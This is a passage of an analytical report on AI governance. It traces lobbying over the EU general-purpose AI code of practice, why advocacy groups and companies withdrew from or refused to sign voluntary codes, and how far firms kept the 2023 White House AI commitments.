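The change to the list of risks that every signatory must assess caused the loudest protest. The second draft divided risks into "selected systemic risks", which were mandatory, and "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy and surveillance. Van der Geest objected that this made protection for fundamental rights optional.

A similar division already existed in the first draft, where providers had to assess six named risks and could choose whether to look at others. The second draft used somewhat firmer language about the others, saying signatories would "commit to considering" them. But elsewhere the chairs only "invited" signatories to draw on that list, so a company could have argued either that considering these risks was required or that it was optional. The new labels mattered because companies could now ask the chairs to move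 a risk into the lower tier.

In confidential papers for EU member states, seen by the investigators, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the optional risks. The third draft listed it as optional. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a provider now had to check for an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

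The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or at least worked from a common text. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the AI Office had already suggested in the second draft that some of the list might belong in separate guidelines. The companies got the change they wanted, but the chairs may have had their own reasons for making it.

Companies resisted the copyright measures even more strongly than external evaluation, according to a non-profit representative who followed both. The third draft weakened the measure on other people's datasets, mostly by changing what providers had to try to do. Under the second draft, they had to try to assess whether a dataset complied with copyright law. Under the third, they only had to try to obtain adequate information about it. Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a retreat from a duty of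 due diligence to one of "reasonable efforts", but the second draft's measure already had "reasonable efforts" in its title. The final copyright chapter has no separate measure on third-party datasets.

### What companies asked for and did not get

Two unsigned industry papers in the German lobby register show how much more the companies wanted. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* criticized the copyright measures for making providers "demonstrate proof of compliance", a phrase that Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes from the Google and Microsoft papers. It called for removing both the six-monthly reviews and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed some improvements but asked for many further changes.

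Two of its main requests failed.

**External evaluation.** The paper proposed that the code encourage outside assessment without requiring it. It argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that the science is young, and that few qualified assessors exist. Other companies and trade bodies took the same position, and the law firm Slaughter and May noted complaints from tech industry bodies about "burdensome" external assessments. The think tank interface called mandatory third-party assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the process. The final code kept it as a requirement.

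The exceptions reduce the burden. A provider can avoid outside evaluation if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a comparable model, or if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception addresses the industry's point that evaluators are scarce, and it should matter less as more enter the market. The first could exempt many models that are not at the frontier. Even so, a company releasing an unusually capable model must normally let outsiders test it, and safety researchers cared most about such models.

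**Harmful manipulation.** The industry paper asked the chairs to move manipulation off the mandatory list. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company deploys a model and is hard to measure in the model alone, and that the Act already bans manipulative systems. The chairs kept it, although in the second draft they had already dropped "persuasion" from the heading and specified that the manipulation must be harmful.

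Companies also disagreed about the list of risks. *EU AI Act*, a post by Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, criticised the first draft for the attention it gave to some of the listed risks and argued that this would take resources from harms with better recent evidence. Rights groups later made much the same complaint. Hugging Face also had reason to worry because firms with few staff would struggle with the required evaluations. On this issue, the company's beliefs and interests both matched the interests of rights groups.

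### What the protesters defended

After the third draft, civil society groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation) mainly objected that addressing risks to fundamental rights, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, had become voluntary. Its signatories included children's and digital rights organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council and several academics.

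They mainly wanted providers to be required to look for risks, rather than to face stricter tests. Under the third draft, they wrote, companies selected risks instead of discovering them, and several other safeguards depended on that selection. If a provider did not select discrimination, outside evaluators would not test for it, and the provider could argue that it need not tell the firms building on its model about the problem. A single optional clause would thus weaken others that remained mandatory. The row for external evaluation in the table therefore cannot be read on its own, because the duty survived but covered fewer harms for a while.

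The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four working groups, protested separately. It called the change on fundamental rights "unacceptable" and also criticized the weaker rules on transparency and copyright. The contested criteria were still in the text, and CAIDP proposed changing the wording on them from "signatories are encouraged" to "signatories commit to".

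The protest letters do not show rights groups and safety researchers on opposite sides. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on the governance of advanced AI, signed the letter to Virkkunen. Its signatories wanted to add risks to the list, and none asked to remove loss of control or weapons. As *Bridging the Gap* would predict, people who disagreed about which harms mattered most could still support the same amendment. But the chairs insisted on a short list, and the alliance had not decided which risks its members would give up in that case.

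Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including some who had negotiated the Act, also wrote to express "great concern". Their letter probably mattered more, because the chairs had to interpret the Act and some of its negotiators were now telling them that they had misread it.

The final code restored part of what the protesters had lost. A signatory must now consider five broad types of risk, including risk to fundamental rights, and decide which ones its model poses on a systemic scale. The examples in the European Commission's published text include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories must again look for rights risks, which was the most insistent demand in the letter. But the provider still decides whether a rights risk is systemic, a choice it does not have for the four listed risks. The deadlines for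 reporting serious incidents also cover breaches of fundamental rights, which the second draft had left out of the incidents that providers should concentrate on finding.

### Why catastrophic risks stayed on the list

Researchers who worry about catastrophe got more of their subjects onto the code's mandatory list than rights groups did. Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control were on the list in every version. Discrimination was on it in two drafts but in no later version, and privacy and abuse material were never on it.

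They had much less success on outside checks of providers. The first draft asked companies to state when a release would need outside authorisation, including from public authorities. In the second draft, the chairs clarified that the code did not require such authorisation. Many safety researchers support near-miss reports, full public reports and whistleblower protection, but the provisions on all three became weaker. External evaluation remained in a reduced form.

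This fits the earlier prediction from the Advocacy Coalition Framework that companies would sooner accept more testing than let an outsider block a release. Business power predicts the same thing, because a blocked release would harm the largest developers most. The survival of mandatory external evaluation is harder to explain by business power, since industry fought it for months. Institutional filtering does not easily explain why the chairs removed every performance indicator, since the indicators were precise and easy to check and so should have passed the filter.

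Four causes might explain why discrimination was removed from the list while catastrophic risks stayed. Comparing drafts is most useful for ruling out simple versions of these causes, because a factor that stayed the same cannot by itself explain a change.

The Act's wording did not change during the drafting. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk can harm. That definition did not prevent the chairs from listing discrimination in two drafts, but it gave them an argument for removing it. In the second draft, they had described manipulation as a product of advanced capabilities such as persuasion, but discrimination as a product of a model's "propensities", or tendencies. Weak models also discriminate, and on a strict reading of the Act, a risk that does not depend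 on high capability is not systemic, however many people it harms. The legislators who wrote to the Commission rejected that reading, so the Act at most allowed the chairs to remove discrimination.

The chairs' expertise also stayed constant, since the same thirteen names appear under all three drafts. Their backgrounds may help explain the first list, in which four of the six risks mainly concern catastrophe researchers. Ignorance of the other harms does not plausibly explain the later change, because Bengio also chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that the protesters quoted, which lists biased outputs and abuse material among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI.

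Ease of measurement does not fully explain why loss of control outlasted discrimination on the list of risks. The chairs did consider it. Their criteria for the list in the second draft included whether a provider could assess the risk and whether anyone had already done so, and in incident reporting they openly put aside rights breaches in favour of harms that are "more feasible to identify". But if they had ranked the risks by how well anyone could measure them, discrimination would have stayed on the list longer than loss of control, because researchers had been measuring bias in AI systems for years, while tests for loss of control were new and disputed.

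Companies' existing measurements are a better guide. In an explainer for the third draft, which the protesters quoted, the chairs defended their approach partly on the grounds that "many companies are already using" it. The protesters replied that only one of the company safety frameworks cited there seriously addressed human rights and child abuse content, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. By choosing which risks to test for in their own voluntary policies, companies had shaped what counted as established practice before the drafting began. Companies can have this kind of influence without lobbying, and comparing drafts does not reveal it.

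Direct pressure did increase between the second draft and the third. In those twelve weeks Google and Microsoft circulated their papers, Meta announced that it would not sign, and the American vice-president told a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" the technology. Virkkunen promised that the code would create no "extra burden". In April the American government sent a letter opposing the code. These pressures all pushed in the same direction at the same time, so the timing fits industry pressure but does not separate it from American pressure or the Commission's own turn towards deregulation.

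Pressure alone does not explain which requests succeeded, since companies failed to make external evaluation optional or to move manipulation off the list. Pressure plausibly worked where the chairs could find a respectable reason to yield in the Act and a ready alternative in company practice. Discrimination met both conditions. Manipulation met the first less clearly, because the chairs could tie it to advanced capabilities, and it also had supporters among safety researchers and people concerned with democracy. This account was made to fit the texts, so only evidence from other codes or from the chairs could test it properly.

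The companies also had leverage over the chairs that no other participant had, because they could refuse to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a massive waste of resources" if the providers did not sign, so the chairs would give them enough to get their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati thought this was mistaken and that the Commission had more power than it used, because the Act binds companies that do not sign and the Commission could have imposed its own rules. The standard setters Van der Ven studied faced the same problem with fewer alternatives, and requests to weaken a text succeeded most often there too.

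The comparison is weakest for the last stage because the chairs published no draft between 30 March and 10 July. During those months, a few companies reportedly saw the text while most participants did not. The chairs also partly restored the rights risks. Perhaps the legislators' letter outweighed the private meetings, or perhaps the companies had stopped objecting because the provider still made the final judgement. The versions that circulated between March and July would show the order of the changes and whether the text that companies saw in June was stricter than the one they signed.

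## Why groups withdraw or refuse to sign

Providers had leverage over the chairs of the EU code because they could refuse to sign it. Charities and researchers can also withdraw, and several have left efforts to write voluntary rules on AI, usually explaining why in a public letter. A group that leaves gives up its say in the text, even though the people it represents will still be affected by the rules.

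The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). The threat of exit strengthens voice because managers listen more carefully to members who might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave a public good or a public harm. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people educated in state schools.

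### A rough calculation

A group that wants a particular change in a text should stay if

*pB* − *c* − *l* > *qB* − *r*

- *B* is the value of the change to the group.
- *p* is its chance of getting the change from inside, and *q* its chance from outside.
- *c* is the cost of attending.
- *l* is the damage the group does to its own cause by lending legitimacy to a text it opposes.
- *r* is the value of the access it loses by leaving, such as early sight of drafts.

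Suppose a charity wants a code to require outside testing before release and values that requirement at 100 points. All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.06, *q* = 0.03, *c* = 2, *l* = 3, *r* = 1 | 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Leave |
| The chance inside rises to 0.10 | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Stay |
| As in the first row, but a funder pays for attendance | 6 − 0 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Stay |
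| As in the second row, but success outside would bring a law worth 200 | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Either |

With the other numbers as in the first row, the charity breaks even when *p*, its chance of success inside, is 7 per cent. Nobody can tell a 6 per cent chance from an 8 per cent chance in a real negotiation, so two charities with the same beliefs and budget could sensibly make opposite decisions. The devil shift, the tendency to exaggerate an opponent's power, would make a group underestimate *p* and leave too early.

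The inequality leaves out what other groups do. If a charity's allies withdraw, fewer people repeat its arguments, so *p* falls. *l* also rises, because the last charity still taking part supplies all the legitimacy that several used to supply together. Groups therefore have good reason to leave together or not at all.

### Consent to facial recognition

In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer advocates withdrew together from talks on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition. They had taken part for sixteen months. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had convened the talks. The nine came from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In their joint statement (EFF, 2015), they explained that they wanted companies, in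 many situations, to get people's permission before identifying them by their faces. The industry participants would not agree to require permission in even one concrete scenario.

The advocates could not get agreement even on the most extreme case, in which a company tracks someone who has never heard of it down a public street and identifies them by name. They could infer a lot about *p* from this refusal, because a side that rejects the easiest case to agree on will probably reject the harder ones too. EFF concluded that the talks were no longer "an effective use of our resources", and noted that Illinois, Texas and Europe already required consent for commercial systems. It had joined partly because it feared that the police would obtain the face data that companies collected, so it wanted to limit what they collected.

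In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Susan Grant (2015) of the Consumer Federation of America blamed the design of the process. She argued that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain what they did now or might want to do later. In Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) terms, there was no hurting stalemate, because the companies could accept having no code.

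The burden on the largest companies may not fully explain the industry side's refusal to accept a consent rule. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown who signed the statement, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already switched on facial recognition only for customers who chose it. He said the industry associations had taken a less protective position than the companies they represented. If he was right, a consent rule would have required little change from those companies. An association may have to defend its least careful member, or it may want to keep options open for all its members.

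According to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015), one industry group replied that agreement was still possible. It expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and users' control over whether their facial data is shared with anyone who would not otherwise have it. The industry was willing to bargain over these points, which were details in the ACF's sense, but not over whether a company ever needs permission.

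The NTIA released the finished text a year later. In a statement in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), eight advocates and organisations, most of which had taken part in the walkout, complained that the text did not even encourage companies to ask for consent. It encouraged companies to "consider" matters such as whether enrolment was voluntary, without suggesting how. It also encouraged them to give people control over the sharing of their data, but only with unaffiliated third parties that did not already have it. The industry group had offered almost exactly this at the time of the walkout.

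The advocates' departure did not stop the text or visibly improve it. It may have made agreement easier, since the remaining members no longer had to win over the objectors to reach consensus. The advocates did gain something, because they could present the weak text as evidence that Congress needed to act.

### Bans and red lines

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. Large technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016 as a non-profit to work out good practice with researchers and charities. Access Now already had its main reservation when it joined. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it described ethical principles as only a first step that needed to be backed by binding safeguards.

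In its letter resigning from the Partnership on AI, Access Now wrote that civil society's role there was shrinking, and that it had not seen its membership change the companies' attitudes or make them consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, but acknowledged that members' views differed too radically for the Partnership to adopt anything of the kind. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) also reported that the organisation thought the Partnership unlikely to support a ban.

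Access Now also said that more governments were becoming open to banning such technologies, and that it wanted to put its effort there. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a group can win a more valuable change outside the process than inside it. A partnership of companies could at most have recommended that its members stop selling a product, while a legislature could forbid its use.

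Access Now objected to the Partnership's general direction rather than to a particular draft, so there is no single text to compare before and after it left. The Partnership later issued voluntary guidance on other subjects, including synthetic media in 2023. The EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits police use of live facial recognition in public places, but its exceptions make the ban weaker than Access Now had asked for. Many organisations campaigned for the ban, and nobody can say whether Access Now's departure from the Partnership affected it.

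The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger faced a similar disagreement in 2019 and protested without leaving. He belonged to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members wrote ethics guidelines for the EU. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he described how industry representatives and others had insisted on removing the phrase. The final guidelines discussed some of the same uses as "critical concerns".

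Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", meaning that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay regulation. He still considered the guidelines the best available anywhere. His proposed remedy was for universities and civil society to take over the debate from industry.

In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines appeared, the same expert group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited several forms of social scoring. The Act did not restore the red line on autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military uses. Metzinger's article drew attention to the missing red lines, but other members and outside campaigners also wanted limits, so the later measures do not prove that his protest worked. Still, a demand can fail in one document and succeed in the next, and looking at only one text would miss the later success.

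### When a group's own members object

In October 2026 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, left a charter on generative AI that it had helped to write. None of its demands had been refused. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) lists the Society's partners as the Creators' Rights Alliance in Britain and authors' organisations in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

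The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) was for publishers, agents, prize bodies and similar organisations. Signatories promise to assess the risks of each use of generative AI, publish a policy on where they use it, and ask for consent before they train a model on a creator's work. They also promise to favour AI developers who license their training data, where viable alternatives exist.

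Members objected as soon as the Society publicised the charter on 14 October. A day later its chief executive apologised for failing to communicate the charter's purpose. Ganley (2026) insisted in *CEO Blog* that the Society did not encourage the use of generative AI and that no use of it could be truly ethical, given how companies had trained the models. She said people in publishing were already using the technology "in the shadows", and defended the charter as a way to bring that use into the open.

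Her explanation was hard to reconcile with the charter, which committed signatories to "promote responsible and ethical use" of generative AI and listed encouraging ethical adoption among its aims.

In its *AI Charter feedback form* (2026), a survey of members, the Society of Authors suggested dropping "ethical" from the title and replacing "promote", so those words were probably a large part of the problem.

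On 21 October, a week after the launch, the Society of Authors withdrew from the charter. Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, said the Society wanted time to listen to members' views and would discuss next steps at the annual meeting on 19 November. The Bookseller's headline was blunter: *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026). The Society left the wording as it was and kept the survey open.

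In this case, *l* was almost the only term in the calculation that changed. The Society had the text it wanted, but many members thought the charter made a technology they opposed look respectable. A union depends on its members' subscriptions and trust, and when members objected internally, the Society left the charter. A coalition's negotiators can agree on a text that the people they represent will not accept, which is why mediators want delegates to report back throughout a negotiation.

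The charter had little coverage at launch, so withdrawals could not reduce it much. Its launch list had seven signatories. Four were authors' organisations, including the Society itself, and Alma Books was the only publisher.

### Companies that refuse to sign

A company deciding whether to sign a finished code faces a simpler choice than a charity deciding whether to keep attending drafting meetings. The company weighs the benefits of signing against the burden of any commitments that go beyond its existing legal duties and practices. Every commitment in a pledge may add to that burden if no law requires it, but the EU code adds less because the AI Act imposes the underlying duties anyway.

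Meta announced during the drafting that it would not sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, confirmed this on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code's publication. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also sided with the more than 40 European companies that had asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act. Industry papers on the earlier drafts had made the same complaint about scope, especially about mandatory external evaluation.

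xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It announced on 31 July that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Because the code has separate chapters, a company can make the comparison chapter by chapter. Partial signing gave the Commission a safety commitment that it might otherwise have lost, but it also let xAI decline the part that protected writers and publishers.

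The Act still applies to both companies because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are established. The Commission stated that xAI would have to show by other adequate means that it met its transparency and copyright duties, and Meta has to do so for all its duties. Fines have been available since August 2026, so a poorly chosen alternative to the code is now more expensive than it was when the two companies decided.

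Most of the other large developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google and Microsoft had lobbied hard against some of the contents, and Google repeated its concerns when it signed. Losing an argument during drafting is therefore a poor predictor of refusal. The companies may have judged that the remaining differences were less of a burden than closer supervision would be, although this cannot be confirmed from their public statements.

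### Losing votes on a balanced committee

Powerful groups sometimes leave during the drafting as well. The best-documented case is an attempt by the Leonardo Academy, a non-profit standards developer, to write a national standard for sustainable agriculture in the United States. Hatanaka and Konefal studied it in *Legitimacy and Standard Development in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, interviewing 17 people, observing meetings and reading the committee's records.

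The Academy chose 58 committee members from nearly 200 applicants and tried to balance conventional farming against its critics. The starting draft, written by a certification company, largely excluded genetically modified crops and synthetic fertilisers. The biotechnology industry objected, and officials of the US Department of Agriculture tried to get the Academy's accreditation revoked. They failed, but the conventional side's arguments and outside pressure led the committee to vote, with only two objections, to set the draft aside at its first meeting in September 2008.

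The advocates of alternative farming then organised under the name "Earthworms", ran an email list and coordinated their votes by laptop during meetings. The conventional members began to work together in response. In June 2010 the committee adopted guiding principles on economic, social and environmental sustainability by narrow majorities that tended to favour the Earthworms. The votes reflected a dispute over whether sustainable farming could include genetically modified crops.

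Ten conventional members resigned that October, including representatives of the American Farm Bureau and the National Corn Growers Association. They also sent their resignation letter to the media, and 46 national farming organisations added their signatures to it. Three more members left in February 2011, saying other initiatives would probably produce a useful standard faster.

Those who resigned claimed that environmental groups, consultants and organic farming interests dominated the committee. Their opponents replied that those who resigned had complained of bias only after losing. The records partly support each side. Members had disputed the balance since the first meeting, when an environmentalist also complained that his side had too few seats, but the resignations came after the votes. Several Earthworm supporters admitted that they would probably have left too if they had lost.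 When a committee is split almost in half and a bare majority can decide, the losers have little reason to stay.

Hatanaka and Konefal report no budgets, so their case cannot show that wealth made it easier to leave. But the members who left represented most of American agriculture, and they had an alternative.

Work in the subcommittees largely stopped. By April 2011 the Academy had found seven new members, and the committee then raised its required majority from 50 to 60 per cent. Hatanaka and Konefal suggest that the smaller committee may have become more cooperative and efficient. It had a draft by April 2012. People in conventional farming expected the eventual standard to be "niche" or "irrelevant".

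### What a departure takes away

When a weak group leaves, the text mostly loses legitimacy, but when a strong group leaves, the text governs a smaller share of the relevant activity.

| Who left or refused | Main objection | What the text lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy groups, 2015 | No case in which companies must ask consent | Its claim to represent consumers | Text appeared without a consent rule |
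| Access Now, 2020 | No prospect of a ban on mass biometric surveillance | A critical civil society member | Partnership continued with other guidance |
| Society of Authors, 2026 | Members rejected an apparent endorsement of AI | Its leading sponsor | Survey on new wording |
| Meta, 2025 | Legal uncertainty and excessive scope | A large developer | Code unchanged; the Act still applies |
| xAI, 2025 | Copyright and other non-safety provisions | One developer, for the other chapters | Code unchanged; the Act still applies |
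| Conventional farm groups, 2010–2011 | Principles adopted by narrow votes | Most of its potential users, and its balance | Delay, new voting rule, fears of a niche standard |

Losing legitimacy hurts a drafting process only if someone with influence over it cares. Bedoya argued in 2015 that without consumer groups the NTIA talks would be an "industry" process rather than a multistakeholder one, but the NTIA released the text anyway. The Leonardo Academy had less freedom because the American standards body that accredited it required a balanced committee and had already warned it about representation. It had to look for new members before it could make much progress. Under such a rule, a loss of legitimacy delays the work even when the group that leaves has no market power.

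Loss of coverage is more serious when no law backs the text. One of Hatanaka and Konefal's interviewees described the choice as weaker standards over more acres or stronger standards over fewer, and did not think there was a conclusive answer. Suppose a strict standard cuts harm by 40 per cent on each farm that adopts it, but only one farm in ten does. A lenient standard cuts harm by 10 per cent on each adopting farm, and six in ten adopt it. If all the farms are alike, the strict standard reduces total harm by 4 per cent and the lenient one by 6 per cent.

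If the most dangerous models come from three or four companies, a refusal by any one of them could leave a large share of the risk uncovered, however many smaller firms have signed. Drafters of a pledge therefore have a strong reason to satisfy those companies.

The civil society cases fit the ACF fairly well. The privacy groups and Access Now left over principles, after the other side had shown it was willing to discuss details, and the farm dispute also came to a head over principles. But groups choose which reasons to give in a resignation letter, and a principle makes a better public reason than a shortage of staff. Both may have contributed.

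### The case for staying

The NTIA text is the clearest example of the risk of leaving. None of the nine groups was there to object each time the drafters chose "encouraged" or to ask what "control" meant. They might have lost those arguments too, since the industry had already settled its position, but even a small improvement to a weak text can help the people it affects.

Groups that complained while staying in the EU code process did better, since the final code met part of their demand on fundamental rights, though the legislators' letter probably had more influence. The episode shows that a group can criticize a text publicly and still attend the meetings, which reduces *l* and keeps *r*.

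Staying is especially valuable in formal standards bodies, because a group that leaves gives up the power that the consensus rule gives persistent objectors. Returning is also difficult where other experts disregard people who have missed meetings, as Galvagna's interviewees found.

Access to drafts also helps a group's outside campaign, because the group can object in time only to wording it has seen. Leaving may therefore lower *q* as well as forfeit *r*. Hirschman's worry about the most demanding members strengthens this argument. If the strictest critics leave first, the more accommodating groups that remain can still make the text appear broadly supported.

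Leaving makes more sense when the others have refused even the easiest version of a demand, when the text will have little legal force, and when legislators are ready to listen. In 2020, Access Now could reasonably believe that the last two conditions held. The privacy groups had good evidence for the first, and existing laws in Illinois and Texas gave them some hope of the third. A charity would need much stronger reasons to leave the drafting of a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because companies that follow the standard will have a presumption of conformity whether or not the charity took part.

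Threatening to leave can be more useful than leaving, but mainly for groups the drafters need. A large developer can offer to sign in exchange for a change to the text. A small charity acting alone has less to offer, and if the drafters refuse its demand, it must either leave or lose credibility. Nine charities acting together have more bargaining power, if they make the threat while the text can still be changed.

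### Groups that left quietly

All these cases are known because somebody wrote a letter, an article or a press release. Most departures are probably never documented this way. For example, a charity's only AI specialist may change jobs, or a grant may end, and the organisation stops sending anyone to meetings.

Some participants in the public cases seem to have left quietly. The nine advocates in 2015 described themselves as all the privacy advocates who had taken part "in the full process", which suggests that others had taken part for a while and dropped out. The Leonardo Academy's committee had 58 members in 2009 and 48 in early 2012. Thirteen resigned publicly and at least seven joined, so at least four more must have left without a public resignation. A national consumer group that loses its standing in the European AI committee through absence has in effect withdrawn, though it may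 never have decided to.

The missing cases probably differ from the recorded ones. Groups with press officers and firm principles are more likely to announce a departure, while groups that run out of time or money have little to gain from publicity. The public record therefore makes *l* look more important than it is and *c* less important. It also omits companies that never considered signing, since nobody asks a little-known firm why it didn't sign. A researcher could correct some of this bias by comparing attendance lists from the first and last meetings and interviewing everyone who stopped attending, but the European AI committee's lists are not public.

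## Codes that companies and governments write without open drafting

Companies and governments have also settled several AI codes among themselves, without public drafts or a comment round. Groups that were not admitted to the drafting could not walk out of it. Outsiders cannot trace how a request affected the text, so the only evidence is the final wording, the list of signatories and what the signatories did afterwards.

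### What became of the 2023 White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models before release, using both internal and outside testers, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone who has them can use to run the model) and to reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on models, research on harms to society, and the use of AI against problems such as climate change.

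The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed it and had no obligations until it overtook them. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company's score is the share of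 the 30 indicators it met.

| Company | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50.0% each |
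| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43.3% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

(The paper prints 36.7 per cent for Adobe, but its averages are right only if Adobe scored 50.)

The average was 53.3 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the other companies 40.7 per cent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments.

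Wang and colleagues also found that the July signatories scored higher than the September ones, but this is almost the same as finding that Forum members scored higher, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored no better than the weakest September signatories. Early signing therefore seems to matter less than membership, or than the size and staff that usually go with it, though this inference rests on one company.

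The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 published no evidence on any of the three indicators. The next lowest score was 34.4 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for all the kinds of risk the text names, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest score, 92.2 per cent for labelling sound and images, is partly inflated because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had a commercial reason to publicise anyway.

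A criterion can remain in the texts of voluntary codes while most signatories give no sign of acting on it. For example, the protection of model weights was in the 2023 commitments, and a similar measure is in the G7 code of conduct, so a comparison of the texts alone would count it as a success. The counts of successful comments in earlier studies have the same limit, because they do not measure whether signatories act on a criterion.

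It is harder to establish how far the companies fell short in practice. They had promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reports, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Wang and colleagues concede this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. The scores may also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also do not measure whether a company did anything it would not have done without signing.

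Vague wording made the scoring difficult. The companies had committed "generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", without saying what would be enough. Lake's institutional filtering should remove such phrases, but they may have stayed because nobody had to administer these commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would prove it was met. They also recommend that commitments fit the kind of company that signs and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

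### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from unnamed sources quoted by the technology news site The Information in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They said the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) relayed the report, including the body's tentative name, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but had not verified it.

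The companies modeled their planned AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It is effective largely because the law supports it. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to belong, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers, so a company that disliked a ruling could perhaps leave.

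*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, gives the fullest list of the body's intended tasks. The body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit outside auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. That last task would address the main weakness of the 2023 text, but the companies that made the commitments would also decide what counts as keeping them.

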